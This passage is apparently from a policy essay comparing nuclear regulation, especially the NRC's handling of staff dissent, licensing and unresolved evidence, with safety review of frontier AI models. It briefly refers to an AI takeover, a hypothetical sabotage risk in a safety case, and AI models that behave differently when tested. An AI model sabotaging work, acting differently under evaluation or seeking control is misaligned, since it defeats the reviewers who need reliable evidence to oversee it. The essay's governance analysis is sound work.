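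### Is a reactor a fair comparison?

*Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause a catastrophe. It compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by an AI system that does not share human goals, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of the AI risk can seem less clear. RSIS (2023) claims only that AI regulators have much to learn from the nuclear experience, even though the comparison is inexact.

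A developer should have to show that a model is safe enough for ordinary uses in which a mistake could hurt people. This case for nuclear-style rules does not depend on believing in an AI takeover. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) described the argument that AI could cause human extinction as resting on a hypothetical and unproven risk that today's language models will soon lead to artificial general intelligence.

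Much of the published criticism of nuclear models for AI is about nonproliferation, not how the NRC handles staff dissent. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) is about the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. They may be right about treaties, but employees can have a right to a written answer even if inspectors cannot count computer chips the way they count uranium.

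One common criticism of comparing AI to nuclear technology, that AI is general-purpose, does apply to safety reviews. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) listed this among AI's differences from nuclear weapons, and AI also differs in this way from a reactor, which makes heat at one site. A model may be safe for answering questions but unsafe for running a company's computers, so a reviewer has to object to a particular use, and the safety case has to specify which uses it covers.

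Reactor reviews have three other advantages that AI reviews often lack.

**Licensing power.** Doubts inside the NRC could have delayed TerraPower's permit for Kemmerer, but no federal reviewer can hold up an AI release in the same way. A company can partly make up for this by requiring itself to answer every formal objection before a release, but it can also change that rule when a competitor gets ahead. Several of the proposals above would create a licence, and the case for a government-run dissent channel would be much stronger if one of them became law.

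**Settled criteria.** An NRC reviewer can argue that an application does not meet a specific regulation. Hatz describes a proposal by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues for "affirmative safety", under which AI developers would have to show that certain risks were below limits set in advance. In the invented case, the reviewer could dispute whether the risk was below the 1% limit. If the safety case had contained only the claim that sabotage was "unlikely", her managers could have agreed with all her numbers and released the model anyway.

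**Calculable physics.** Engineers can calculate how much heat a shut-down reactor produces. *When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) argues that AI systems built with techniques like deep learning can't be directly analysed, specified or audited against regulations, because their behaviour emerges unpredictably from training. This is the most serious objection to comparing AI with nuclear power. But the paper also argues that governments should not wholly discard the expert agency model that worked for aviation and nuclear power. It recommends licensing, mandatory disclosure about training data and models, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) and the ability to intervene quickly.

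Many NRC disputes have not been about physics either. For example, *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at Unit 3 of the Palo Verde plant, where one of two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to keep running for up to 10 days with one generator. The NRC approved the owner's requests to extend this to 21 days and then to 62. NRC staff challenged the approvals with differing professional opinions (DPOs). An engineer can estimate the chance that the plant will need the missing generator within 62 days, but someone still has to judge whether that chance is acceptable.

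The dispute over the new inspection threshold was also about judgement, and Hopenfeld's estimate of risk depended heavily on how often operators would make mistakes. So people can at least use the NRC's procedures to argue about incomplete evidence.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the two sides in a reactor dispute can often agree on an experiment that would narrow their disagreement. The staff's tests of water jets on metal helped the panel judge one of Hopenfeld's claims, and the metal's behavior did not depend on whether it was being tested. When an AI model might behave differently under testing, the two sides can disagree about what any test result means, and a panel will have to answer "unresolved" more often.

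An AI company therefore needs a rule for what happens to the model when a panel cannot decide. In principle, the NRC counts a gap in the evidence against the applicant. AI developers should likewise limit a model to the uses that the undisputed evidence supports. This would cost them money when the objector was wrong, but it would give them a reason to settle the question quickly. Without such a rule, even a well-chosen panel could spend a month on an objection and find it plausible, with no effect on how the model is used.

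The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues in *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) that governments are undermining nuclear regulation to serve the AI industry. Data centres need electricity, but nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years, and the institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* says they cannot safely match the pace of AI development. Its *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* adds that executive orders told the NRC to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits. In the institute's view, both departments have an incentive to speed up AI and lack relevant experience.

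If political pressure for AI can weaken a nuclear regulator that is more than 50 years old, a new AI regulator would probably be easier to weaken. This is a good reason to put an outside committee's main powers into law, as Congress did for the ACRS, and to keep some channels inside companies, where a change of government cannot close them.

In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra, who supports nuclear power, explained its safety record by saying that "we spend a lot of time doing the licensing" and learning from what goes wrong. AI companies would gain little from copying every form the NRC uses if their reviewers had no time to find mistakes.

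They also need reviewers who can still find mistakes without AI. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that using AI in the nuclear industry could deskill the people who operate, regulate and study reactors. The same could happen at an AI company whose staff use its own models to write and check safety cases. A reviewer should work through at least part of the evidence by hand before signing, particularly when assessing whether the model can be trusted.
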